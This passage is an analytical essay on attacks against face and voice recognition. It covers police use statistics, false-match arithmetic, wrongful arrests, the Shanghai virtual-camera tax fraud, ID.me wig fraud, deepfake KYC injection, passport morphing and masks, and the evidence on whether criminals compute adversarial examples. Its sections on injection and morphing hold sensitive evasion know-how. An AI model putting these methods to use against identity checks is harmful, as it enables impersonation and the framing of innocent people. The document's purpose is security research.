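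The third attacker wants police to blame somebody else. They could compute a picture that scores as a match for that person, or use the person's photo. Suppose the computed picture matches half the time in a police system the attacker doesn't know, and the officer who looks at it accepts the likeness one time in five, since such pictures often look little like their targets. The computed picture then succeeds 10% of the time. If a real photo passes each stage 90% of the time, it succeeds 81% of the time and takes no work to make, so it is the better choice however much the attacker stands to gain.

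The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of Nick, a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville whose surname the outlet withholds. In May 2025 a man on a dating app sent photos of Nick to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Investigators told Nick that they had used face recognition to identify him from the photos. The match was correct, because the photos did show Nick, but they arrested him without first obtaining the account's records, which would have led them to a man with an earlier conviction for the same offence. The sender was using Nick's face as his own, and there is no evidence that he wanted Nick in particular to take the blame.

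### How much police use face searches

Police in England and Wales search faces in three ways, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective searches compare a face in an image from a crime scene, usually from CCTV or a phone, with photos of people police have arrested. Officers run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, and some forces also have their own systems. In operator-initiated searches, an officer photographs someone in the street and checks the picture from a phone.

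Results for live face recognition vary widely between forces:

| Force | Period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon fixed cameras | October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Metropolitan Police, all deployments | September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 3,100 |
| Greater Manchester, five city-centre deployments | December 2025 to January 2026 | 114,484 | 14 | 8,200 |
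| Hampshire and Isle of Wight | Year to October 2026 | 406,001 | 26 | 15,600 |
| Essex | 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| British Transport Police, London stations | Pilot reported in June 2026 | Over 330,000 | No correct alerts | |

The London total comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the Croydon figures from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists each deployment separately. The Hampshire row is from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, and the station pilot from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

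The Essex figures come from The Guardian and are repeated in *England*, an article by the civil liberties charity Statewatch. The same article reports only 44 arrests in London from 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026. That figure is hard to believe, because the Metropolitan Police had made just over 1,400 such arrests by October 2025, and Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) put the total at around 2,500 in May 2026.

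Arrests are also an imperfect measure. Suffolk police recorded four arrests during three operations in August 2026, but two were at a deployment where the software raised no alerts. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

Police use of face recognition is growing. The Home Office is paying for 40 more facial recognition vans, which will bring the total to 50. On 17 November 2026 the Metropolitan Police gave 100 officers handheld devices for a six-month trial, described in Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. A wanted person can walk round a van with signs beside it, but can't avoid a scan that way once an officer is pointing a phone at them. An accessory designed to confuse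 the software is also least useful at that point, because the officer can see it from arm's length.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida runs FACESNXT, a search system that 221 local, state and federal agencies can use. It holds about 15 million arrest photos and 25 million driving licence photos, so most people in it are there because they have a driving licence.

Immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which had run more than 100,000 checks by about January 2026, according to agency officials in The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also planned a version for local police who work under its authority, potentially at more than 1,000 agencies. Some local officers already had access by June 2026, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition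 app* (Anderson, 2026).

According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, that version compares a face with more than 250 million government travel and visa records. The officer receives either a message not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. Someone at risk of deportation could gain a great deal from a wrong answer. The Department of Homeland Security says officers never use the app's results as the sole or main basis for action, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*.

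### One in a million, a million times

The size of these databases changes what a false match rate means. If the rate is one in a million, a single comparison between strangers correctly finds no match with probability 0.999999. A search of a million strangers has to do this a million times, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

If searches average one false match each, about 37% produce none, 37% produce one and 26% produce two or more. In general, with N people in the database and a false match rate f, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is about 1 − e^(−N × f), where e is about 2.718.

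| Database | People or records | Average false matches per search at one in a million | False match rate needed for a 1% chance of any |
|---|---|---|---|
| London live watchlist | 17,000 | 0.017 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Example above | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| FACESNXT | 40 million | 40 | 1 in 4 billion |
| ICE app for local police | 250 million | 250 | 1 in 25 billion |

These sums are approximate because they treat every comparison as independent and every record as a different person, while in practice relatives look alike and many people have several photos on file. They still show why a "match" from a very large database is weak evidence by itself, even when the software is excellent.

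A small watchlist can still produce many false alerts if the cameras scan enough people. If London's watchlist held about 17,000 faces throughout the year to September 2025, the cameras made about 51 billion comparisons as three million people passed. Reuters reports ten false alerts, which implies a false match rate of around one in five billion. At one in a million, there would have been about 51,000. In the Manchester log, the five deployments in the table made about a billion comparisons, and the police recorded none of their 55 alerts as false, which also suggests a very low rate.

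A passer-by therefore has almost no chance of matching a particular wanted person by accident, and an attacker trying to cause such a match would need a far higher score than the one required for the one-in-a-million benchmark. The strict threshold also makes it easier for a wanted person to avoid being matched.

When a retrospective search returns a ranked list with no threshold and the offender is not in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong.

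### Errors that nobody sees

When live face recognition finds no match, it deletes the picture at once. This protects the public, but it also means that a successful dodge leaves no record, so the police don't know that a wanted person has passed and nobody can check later. In the British Transport Police pilot, the cameras scanned 330,000 faces without one correct alert. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist used those stations on those days, or perhaps several did and the software missed them. The log would look the same either way, so operational figures can't show how often dodging works.

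A false match, by contrast, triggers an alert, and an officer compares the pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The Metropolitan Police told Reuters that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. But police still spoke to four of eight people whom the system had wrongly identified, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. In February 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the cameras matched him to a picture of his brother, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

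Dodging is therefore the more attractive attack on a watchlist camera. It has to fool only the software, it does not require a particular victim, and a dodger who fails is no worse off than with a bare face, unless the disguise attracts attention.

At a passport gate or in a banking app, an attacker benefits from a false match, whereas someone evading a police search benefits from a missed one. A missed match sends the traveller to a border officer or the customer to a helpline. A false match lets the attacker through without an alert, because the operator sees what looks like an ordinary traveller or customer. Someone who has a reason to avoid using their own name at a border has to impersonate the holder of another passport. The real holder may never find out, whereas a bank customer will sooner or later notice the missing money.

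People who try to evade recognition are less safe from retrospective searches, because the police keep the picture. A face that today's software can't match may match next year, after an upgrade or after the person's next arrest. A disguise worn at a crime scene therefore has to defeat future software too. The Metropolitan Police plans to let its handheld devices search an "Unsolved Crime Cache" once the trial ends, so a stop in the street could connect somebody to an old crime.

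The same is true of recorded speech. A prisoner who fools software that identifies voices on phone calls, or a suspect whose altered recording produces a garbled transcript, has evaded only the automatic stage, because a person can still listen to the recording if the operator kept it. The attack still helps because nobody listens to thousands of hours of calls without a reason to pick one, and a transcript without suspicious words doesn't provide a reason. An attacker who becomes a suspect for other reasons loses that protection.

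### When the human check fails

Wrongful arrests show that the human check in retrospective searches does not always catch false matches. In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* counted 15 known cases in the United States. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, gave a figure of at least 16 in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Both figures are minimums. The same article cites an ACLU lawyer who says that police sometimes deliberately leave the software out of their notes, in which case an innocent person may never learn how police identified them.

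Robert Dillon's case shows how a witness's identification can fail to be an independent check on a face recognition match. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A face recognition search returned Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, as a 93% match, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). A restaurant employee then picked his photo from a line-up, and police used the two identifications to obtain a warrant. But the software had chosen Dillon because he resembled the man on the video, so a witness who remembered that man was likely to choose him too, and the second identification added much less evidence than it seemed to.

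Other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. An employee had called the suspect a regular, and licence plate readers had no record of Dillon's car in the area. Prosecutors dropped the charges. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his federal lawsuit calls the system error-prone and accuses the police of using it in place of an investigation.

In August 2024, a man in Kentucky tried to cash a suspicious cheque with a Texas driving licence. The bank teller thought the licence looked false and refused. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report, detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's video through face recognition and settled on Alain Vizcay Osorio, who had been at work in Nebraska that day. The pictures in the case file show two men with different head shapes, hair and features. Yet in the complaint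 he signed, Kilmer said that he had found the photo with "investigative tools", compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. The judge held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's conclusion, and that Kilmer could not claim immunity at this stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet ruled on the facts.

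Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, was in jail from 14 July to 24 December 2025 and lost her home and her car after a false face recognition match. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used stolen identities to take money from banks. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes Lipps's claim that a detective relied on a match from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches, without corroborating it. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges based on it.

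According to the lawsuit, the Fargo police searched with the photo on one of the thief's fake identity cards rather than a frame from the surveillance video. This matters more to an attacker than the rest of Lipps's case, because a criminal can't do much about a bank's camera but can choose the photo on a fake card. Nobody has alleged that this thief chose hers to incriminate Lipps, but someone else could do so deliberately and, as with Nick's photos, without any mathematics.

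Wrongful arrests have also happened with smaller databases and outside the United States. A casino in Reno, Nevada, detained Jason Killinger in 2023 after its cameras flagged him as a "100% match" for a banned guest, and he spent about 11 hours in custody, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the arresting officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and had none. In January 2026, English police held Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for nearly ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes. Officers had compared the pictures themselves before arresting him, but still misidentified him.

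Banks also start some of these searches. A letter published by the ACLU (2026) quotes a SunTrust investigator's memo telling Maryland police how the bank had arrived at a fraud suspect. A name had been "suggested, using facial recognition software", in an alert on a network called Crimedex, and somebody had then compared arrest photos with the bank's stills. When a detective received the name, the software's suggestion already looked like the result of an investigation.

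All of these accounts describe ordinary errors or photos, not computed attacks. They still raise p in the model for anyone who wants another person blamed, because if officers accept a match without corroboration, the attacker only needs to fool the software.

### Three things that raise the gain

People can change a leaked password but not their face or voice, so a good photo or voice recording stays useful to a thief for years, across every service that uses the same kind of check. Police and governments also keep face photos for a long time. The UK keeps passport data, including faces, for 80 years, and Merseyside Police found about 300,000 arrest photos that it should already have deleted.

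This point applies less to computed attacks. A face reconstructed from one network's scores may stop working when the supplier replaces the network, so the operator can make the attacker start again even though the customer can't. A plain photo keeps working, which gives attackers another reason to prefer it.

Agencies also share suppliers. The Japanese company NEC provides the face recognition for the Metropolitan Police's live cameras and new handheld devices, and the same NeoFace algorithm runs in Mobile Fortify. Suffolk police borrowed NEC equipment from Bedfordshire. For retrospective searches, the British government plans to offer all forces a single algorithm from the French company Idemia in 2027. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for British policing, also wants a shared national watchlist, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would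 be vital*.

When many police forces use the same software, an attacker can spread fixed costs over more buyers. Suppose it takes $100,000 to find a pattern that reliably defeats one supplier's software, and that buyers would pay $200 for it. The developer needs 500 buyers to break even, which is much more plausible if the software runs in 50 police areas than in one. This example somewhat overstates the danger, because forces may run different versions at different thresholds, and wearable patterns have generally had to be recalculated for each wearer. Shared software is also easier to test thoroughly, and one fix reaches every force. On balance, sharing software makes a successful attack more valuable but probably a little harder to find.

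The last feature doesn't require an actual attack. Once researchers have shown that an altered picture can produce a false match, any defendant can ask whether that happened in their case. Asking takes almost no effort and carries no penalty. American defence lawyers already contest face matches on other grounds. The NACDL's *State v. Tolbert brief*, which a national association of defence lawyers helped to write for an Ohio appeal, calls the technology inherently unreliable and argues that a match can't serve as a positive identification. That argument concerns ordinary error and a detective's misleading warrant application. A claim of tampering would go further, and would be weaker unless the defendant could point to someone who had the chance to alter the picture.

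How well the argument works depends on what other evidence the prosecution has. If a match is only a lead and the case rests on fingerprints, bank records or a confession, doubts about the match may not matter to the jury. The Kentucky ruling pushes police towards that kind of case, so it should protect innocent defendants and make the possibility of attack less useful to guilty ones.

### Whether scrutiny cancels the motive

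However, the places where an attacker would gain most also have officers, auditors and the threat of prison, so the risk may deter as many people as the potential gain attracts.

Police use of face recognition now gets more scrutiny. The British government plans to create a regulator that can halt a force's use of the technology, and to require independent tests for bias. Essex police paused their live face recognition cameras in March 2026 over accuracy and bias, then changed their procedures. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, made 107 recommendations after auditing five forces.

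Audits of police face recognition focus on fairness and privacy. They check whether the system wrongly flags people, whom it flags, and how long the police keep the pictures. Improving on these points reduces false matches but does not show how many wanted people the system missed. None of the published measures requires a police force to test whether a disguise would defeat its cameras.

Public debate has also been mostly about live cameras, where an officer stands a few metres away and false alerts are rare. Controls are weaker on retrospective searches, in which the picture may come from the offender. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that all three urgent recommendations in the regulator's audit of the Metropolitan Police concerned these searches.

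Heavier penalties deter people who have little to gain from an attack, such as someone who is not on any watchlist and is only curious whether the patterned glasses work. They have less effect on the wanted person in the earlier example. If the penalty for getting caught in the glasses rises from 100 to 150 and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the value of the glasses falls only from 33.5 to 28.5. Someone who already faces years in prison has little reason to fear a few more months.

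The chance of getting caught matters more to a fraudster than the sentence. If closer monitoring raised that chance from 1% to 5%, the expected penalty would rise from $100 to $500 per customer. The fraudster would then lose money on both kinds of clone at a bank with the better of the two detectors, but would still earn about $4,000 per customer from the altered clone at a bank with the weaker one. Closer monitoring therefore removes the motive only where the technical defence is already decent.

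The objection holds for only some attackers. It is strongest for anyone trying to frame another person through a police search, because officers can foil the plan by doing ordinary detective work on the match. Kilmer may now have to pay damages himself, which gives other detectives reason to be careful. None of this affects an attacker who walks past the camera unrecognised.

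## Recorded attacks and what real attackers use

Starting in 2018, two people in Shanghai used strangers' photos to get past the city tax office's face check. This is probably the best-known crime against a face recognition system, and it didn't involve computing inputs to fool a neural network.

According to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, the attackers bought identity details and high-definition face photos on an online black market and opened accounts in the tax system in the victims' names. They obtained cheap phones with modified software and a virtual camera app, which passes a video file to other apps as if it came from the phone's camera. Another program turned each still photo into a video with blinking eyes. The tax system accepted the videos, and the attackers sent out false invoices under the stolen identities.

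Prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district described what appears to be the same case in 2021. Yuan (2021) reported in Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News* that the faces also nodded and opened their mouths. The group had used the same method to help other people pass face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. The case ended in criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information, and the prosecutors called breaking face recognition a new form of that crime.

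### Invoices worth 500 million yuan

Published accounts give similar figures for the fraud but differ on what those figures measure. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the suspects, surnamed Wu and Zhou, netted 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) in less than two years. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that they collected $77 million, and MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, on which Biometric Update based its story, gives $76.2 million as the value of the invoices.

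The newspaper's version makes more sense. The face value of a false invoice is the price of goods or services that nobody supplied. Chinese companies need official invoices to prove their expenses, so a company that wants to look less profitable may pay a forger a small share of the face value for a false one. A 1% fee on 500 million yuan would be 5 million yuan.

The tax office's loss would be somewhere in between. According to Yuan, these were ordinary VAT invoices, which a buyer can generally use to claim an expense but not to reclaim VAT. If the buyers had used every invoice to reduce profits taxed at China's standard 25% rate, they would have avoided 125 million yuan in tax.

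This kind of confusion is easy because Chinese reports often state the total amount "involved". *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (Chen, 2023) describes a gang that broke into a computer system, inflated a company's oil stocks and sold false invoices to oil firms. The case involved over 100 billion yuan ($14.5 billion), which can hardly have been the gang's profit.

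In the incentive model, the attackers' gain is only the money they keep. If the attackers in the Shanghai case took a fee of around 1%, they would have gained millions of yuan, not hundreds of millions. That would still be a strong incentive, given the costs. Biometric Update also reports that online services would defeat a face check for 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38.

### Why MITRE calls it an adversarial attack

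MITRE describes the Shanghai fraud as "an adversarial attack", and AVID files it under "Adversarial Example", though nobody computed a perturbation. This is because ATLAS breaks each case into techniques, and the Shanghai record includes "Evade AI Model", which describes a result, in this case that the software accepted someone it should have refused. The record does not include "Craft Adversarial Data", a separate technique that covers designing the input to exploit a model. The record for MITRE's own test with a printed face pattern includes both.

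The label is defensible under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition of an adversarial example, which covers an animated photo made to pass a liveness check. As with the portrait under coloured light, the matcher identified the face correctly. The liveness check failed, as did the assumption that the video came from the phone's camera. So despite the label, the case is not evidence that criminals use the methods in the research literature.

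ATLAS also mixes crimes with demonstrations by researchers. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes its records, marks the Shanghai case as an "incident" and *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, the printed-pattern test, as an "exercise". Five of the records concern face checks:

| Case | Who did it | What reached the system | Computed to exploit the recogniser? | Result |
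|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Criminals | Animated photos, through a virtual camera | No | False invoices worth 500 million yuan |
| ID.me, 2020 | One fraudster | Forged licences and selfies in wigs | No | At least $3.4 million |
| ProKYC | Criminals | A deepfake video matching a false identity document | No | Accounts under false identities |
| iProov, 2025 | The company's own testers (exercise) | A live face swap, through a virtual camera | No | Access in a test environment |
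| Printed pattern, 2020 | MITRE's own testers (exercise) | A pattern in front of the camera | Yes | The service named the wrong person |

The only attack in the table that involved a calculation against a recogniser was an exercise.

iProov sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other checks fail. iProov (2025) announced in December 2025 that ATLAS had published the scenario, and SecurityBrief reported that the company's team had run it in a test environment. The republished record, PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, ends with the remark that the researchers "could then have caused financial harm". Nobody lost money.

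The exercise still helps show what an attack requires. The Shanghai attackers needed phones with modified software. According to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, iProov's method can work on an Android phone with the manufacturer's restrictions still in place, so the attacker has one less thing to buy or set up.

ProKYC is a tool for opening accounts under a false identity. PromptRiskDB describes how the tool generates a selfie video with the same face as the identity document, then substitutes the video for the camera's signal. The record ends with access to an account and does not show how much anyone stole this way. Research on banks' remote identity checks also focuses on generated likenesses. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) evaluates the face-swapping methods that real attackers use.

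### When the face really does match

The attack on ID.me needed even less technology. ID.me checks identities for US government agencies, including the one that pays unemployment benefits in California. Eric Jaklitsch, from New Jersey, collected other people's names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. He photographed himself in wigs, obtained forged driving licences with those pictures and the victims' details, and uploaded each licence with a selfie. The software correctly matched the two pictures, because both showed Jaklitsch.

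FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reported an early allegation of 78 claims, of which the state granted about 68, for roughly $900,000, or about $13,000 per successful claim. The later ATLAS record, as republished by PromptRiskDB, lists at least 180 claims and at least $3.4 million. The fraudster was sentenced to nearly seven years for wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to *Bypassing ID.me AI identity verification*, a short online case study.

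Searching for the same face across many applications might have helped. A better matcher would not have, because it would have given the licence and the selfie an even higher match score. Matchers work on a tight crop of the face, so a wig probably changes the template much less than it changes a reviewer's first impression. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* mocked the company for falling for an obvious wig, but also noted ID.me's defence that it had referred the case itself.

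Some fraudsters tried to disguise their faces. ID.me says it saw masks on 2% to 2.5% of all claims in November and December 2020. This is a supplier's figure and counts only the attempts the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many masks got through.

Other fraudsters got real people to file claims in their own names. Krebs on Security (2021) described some who were tricked by a fake job offer and others who were promised a share of the money. The fraudster told the willing ones to say their identity had been stolen if the police came. Biometric checks can work correctly and still approve these claims, because the face is live and belongs to the person on the document, and the camera feed is genuine.

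An Idaho case that ended in August 2026 lasted much longer. According to *Unknown Man Sentenced to Prison for Using Identity of Deceased Child* (2026), from the US Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG), a man used a dead child's birth certificate to get state identity cards in 2002, 2010 and 2014. In 2022 he used it again to get a Star Card, Idaho's version of the stricter federal identity card. The judge sentenced him to 61 months in prison and ordered him to repay $283,977.40, and the announcement still calls him an unknown man. A face check against any of his cards would have confirmed the false name, because the card was genuine and the photo was his. Face recognition software could have exposed him only by matching his face to a record under another name, if one existed.

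### Passports that fit two people

Morphing also exploits trust in documents, but it involves altering a face image. Software blends portraits of two people into one picture, and one of them uses it to apply for a passport. Both can then travel on the same genuine passport. According to Europol, this works where applicants supply their own photo, and it lets someone on a watchlist travel under an accomplice's name.

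The geometry of templates shows why it is possible. Suppose the morph's template lies exactly halfway between those of the two people, a and b, whose own similarity is c. Its similarity to each of them is then

√((1 + c) / 2)

For two strangers with c = 0 this is 0.71, well above the open ArcFace model's threshold of 0.54. But the gate compares the passport with a new picture of the traveller, taken in different light and perhaps years later. That picture might score 0.7 against the traveller's original portrait. If the difference is unrelated to the accomplice's face, the score against the morph falls to about 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.50, and the gate stays closed. If the accomplice resembles the traveller, with c = 0.3, the score is about 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.56, and the gate opens.

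This is a simplification, since blending two pictures does not put the template exactly halfway, but it is consistent with Europol's statement that the two people must look fairly similar. An officer also has to accept the resemblance. Europol cites research in which even trained experts rarely spotted more than 60% of manipulated photos.

Europol believes that a number of morphed passports have circulated in recent years, but says there are no exact figures. It proposes photographing applicants in the passport office, which would end the attack however good morphing software becomes.

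### Masks, and voices aimed at people

In 2010 a young man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Canada in a silicone mask of an elderly white man. A flight attendant noticed his youthful hands, and some mask shops responded to the news by selling matching gloves. Europol lists the incident among attacks on border control and cites a news report of a 2011 Hong Kong conviction over the disguise. Europol's account mentions no face recognition software, so the people he fooled were probably staff.

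Europol puts a generic silicone mask at about €25 and one made to look like a particular person at about $3,000, and expects custom masks to become affordable. Custom masks have got past ordinary face recognition in up to 57% of laboratory attempts. People with a strong enough reason will evidently pay more than a custom mask costs. Around 2009, women whom Japan had deported paid an average of $9,000 to have their fingerprints altered, by surgery or other means, so that they could get back in. A generic mask is enough for someone who only wants to hide, and much of the demand seems to come from such people. Europol cites a report of jewellery robbers who disguised themselves as pensioners in latex masks.

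The voice-cloning cases Europol records are phone scams. In April 2023 scammers used a cloned voice in a call to a woman in Arizona, told her that her 15-year-old daughter had been kidnapped and demanded $1 million. Other callers imitate a boss who needs a payment approved urgently. Europol places these scams "outside the realm of biometric identification", because the clone has to convince a relative or an employee rather than a speaker verification system. Its chapter on voice includes no case in which a clone got past a bank's voice check.

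That is surprising at first, since Amazon's Voice ID accepted 69% of unaltered clones in 2023. But a scammer who deceives the customer does not need to fool the voice check, because the customer phones the bank to send the money, speaks in their own voice and can answer the security questions. A criminal using a clone needs a victim enrolled in voice verification, the account details and an operator who notices nothing odd. Banks also have little reason to publicise a clone that succeeds.

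### What Europol could count

Europol wrote in 2025 that most weaknesses academics had reported were still at the laboratory stage, and warned readers not to conclude from them that deployed systems are weak. It also said that closely regulated police systems are generally much less exposed than commercial products whose makers put price before security.

Europol's report is only partly reassuring because it covers only presentation attacks, which are made at the camera, microphone or other sensor. It leaves out attacks that inject data behind the sensor, including the method used in the Shanghai fraud. Europol also found that people who work in biometrics have no mechanism for reporting presentation attacks, and therefore no good statistics. National authorities that do keep records classify the attacks differently, and Europol recommends collecting data internationally under a single coding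 scheme.

A shared scheme for classifying attacks would matter as much as more reports. Someone searching existing databases for adversarial examples would find the Shanghai case in AVID and wrongly count it as one. The opposite mistake is just as likely. A bank that caught a deepfake to which a fraudster had added a tiny computed change would probably record it only as a deepfake.

Without official figures, people quote suppliers' counts. In slides hosted by the EU agency eu-LISA, iProov (2023) reported five times as many injection attacks as presentation attacks on the web, and a 149% increase in injection attacks on mobile browsers between the first and second halves of 2022. These figures suggest that attackers have moved from holding things up to the camera towards bypassing it, which fits the Shanghai case. But they cover what iProov's software flagged among its own customers, and iProov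 sells protection against injection attacks.

One police statement seems to describe criminals using computed attacks, though not against face or voice recognition. Biometric Update's *Europol IOCTA cybercrime report reveals growing use of AI models* summarises Europol's 2025 cybercrime assessment, which claims that "adversarial learning" can create fake digital fingerprints capable of bypassing two-factor authentication. A "digital fingerprint" may be a picture of a fingertip, but the phrase more often means the browser and device details by which a website recognises a returning customer. The summary describes what the technique can do but gives no case of its use.

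### The cheapest route

Gilmer and colleagues anticipated this pattern in 2018. They proposed that research on adversarial examples should ask whether the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal without making the model err. If so, the research may be missing something important about the system's security. The man in Idaho and the recruits who filed claims in their own names had an easier way.

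Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that real attackers who do need the model to err can use crude methods. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to evade software that looks for copyrighted video. Viewers can see the difference but don't mind, because they want to watch the fight. By contrast, Gilmer and colleagues called the contests in most academic work on defences "toy games" with no specific security problem behind them.

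Four years later, for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also studied data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority differed from anything in the training data. The researchers examined some of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

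Their data on a 2021 phishing competition help to explain why. Contestants had to get pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's method, since saving days of work can matter more than saving queries.

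This criticism also applies to the face and voice studies. Researchers often compete to use fewer queries, and the low prices they quote usually leave out labour. For instance, the fee of about 20 cents that Kim and colleagues report for a first target on Rekognition doesn't cover designing the query faces or training the network that turns templates back into pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

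Practitioners seem to agree with the criticism. At a research seminar in July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented an extensive survey of people who work with machine learning, and several attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues concluded from the discussions that practitioners did not consider most of the attacks in the literature a problem. The industry workers in the AdvColor study also worried more about visible attacks that anyone could mount. These views are useful evidence of where companies spend their money, but as evidence of what attackers do, they have the same gap as the databases, because practitioners can only report the attacks they have noticed.

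Of this evidence, only the AdvColor interviews came from face or voice recognition. Phishing also suits guesswork, because a phisher can try thousands of pages at almost no cost, while someone at a passport gate usually gets one or two attempts.

Later papers have sometimes made the finding sound stronger than it was. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), about software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade such software. This repeats the 2022 result and does not come from a new search. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) words it better, saying that the researchers were unable to identify such an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues ended a 2023 talk by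 asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### What missing reports can prove

A first reply to the argument is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Several of the face and voice attacks already work this way. A fraudster who keeps adjusting a voice clone until the bank accepts it has made an adversarial example by trial and error, but would not be counted among people who compute gradients.

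The more serious reply is that successful attacks go unseen. A rough calculation shows how far this can take us. Suppose investigators work out the method in 20% of frauds that use photos, forged documents or plain clones, but in only 2% of frauds that use computed examples. If one fraud in ten were of the computed kind, such frauds would make up

(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.1%

of the solved cases. Ten solved cases would then include no computed example about 90% of the time, so finding none would tell us almost nothing. But if nine frauds in ten were of the computed kind, they would make up 47% of solved cases, and the chance of finding none in ten would be about one in 600. Even with a tenfold difference in detection, then, a run of simple cases is good evidence that computed attacks are not the usual method. It is poor evidence that they are rare, and no evidence that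 they do not happen.

How much we can infer from the lack of reports depends on the assumed detection rate, which varies with the attacker's goal. A bank customer whose money disappears will complain, and the bank may still have the recording or picture. When someone dodges a watchlist camera by wearing patterned glasses, nobody complains and no picture is kept. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that these attacks are rare in account fraud, but almost no evidence that dodging is rare.

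A lack of reports also does not show that the defences work. Attackers who can get through with a purchased photo have no reason to try anything harder, so we don't know from the record whether the defences would stop a harder attack.

The last reply is that costs are falling. Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime* summarises a 2025 Europol assessment that generative AI makes it easier for criminals to fake voices and faces and to write sophisticated malware. But the same tools also make simple attacks cheaper. If a plain clone and a computed adversarial change both become ten times cheaper, the clone is still the better choice wherever it works.

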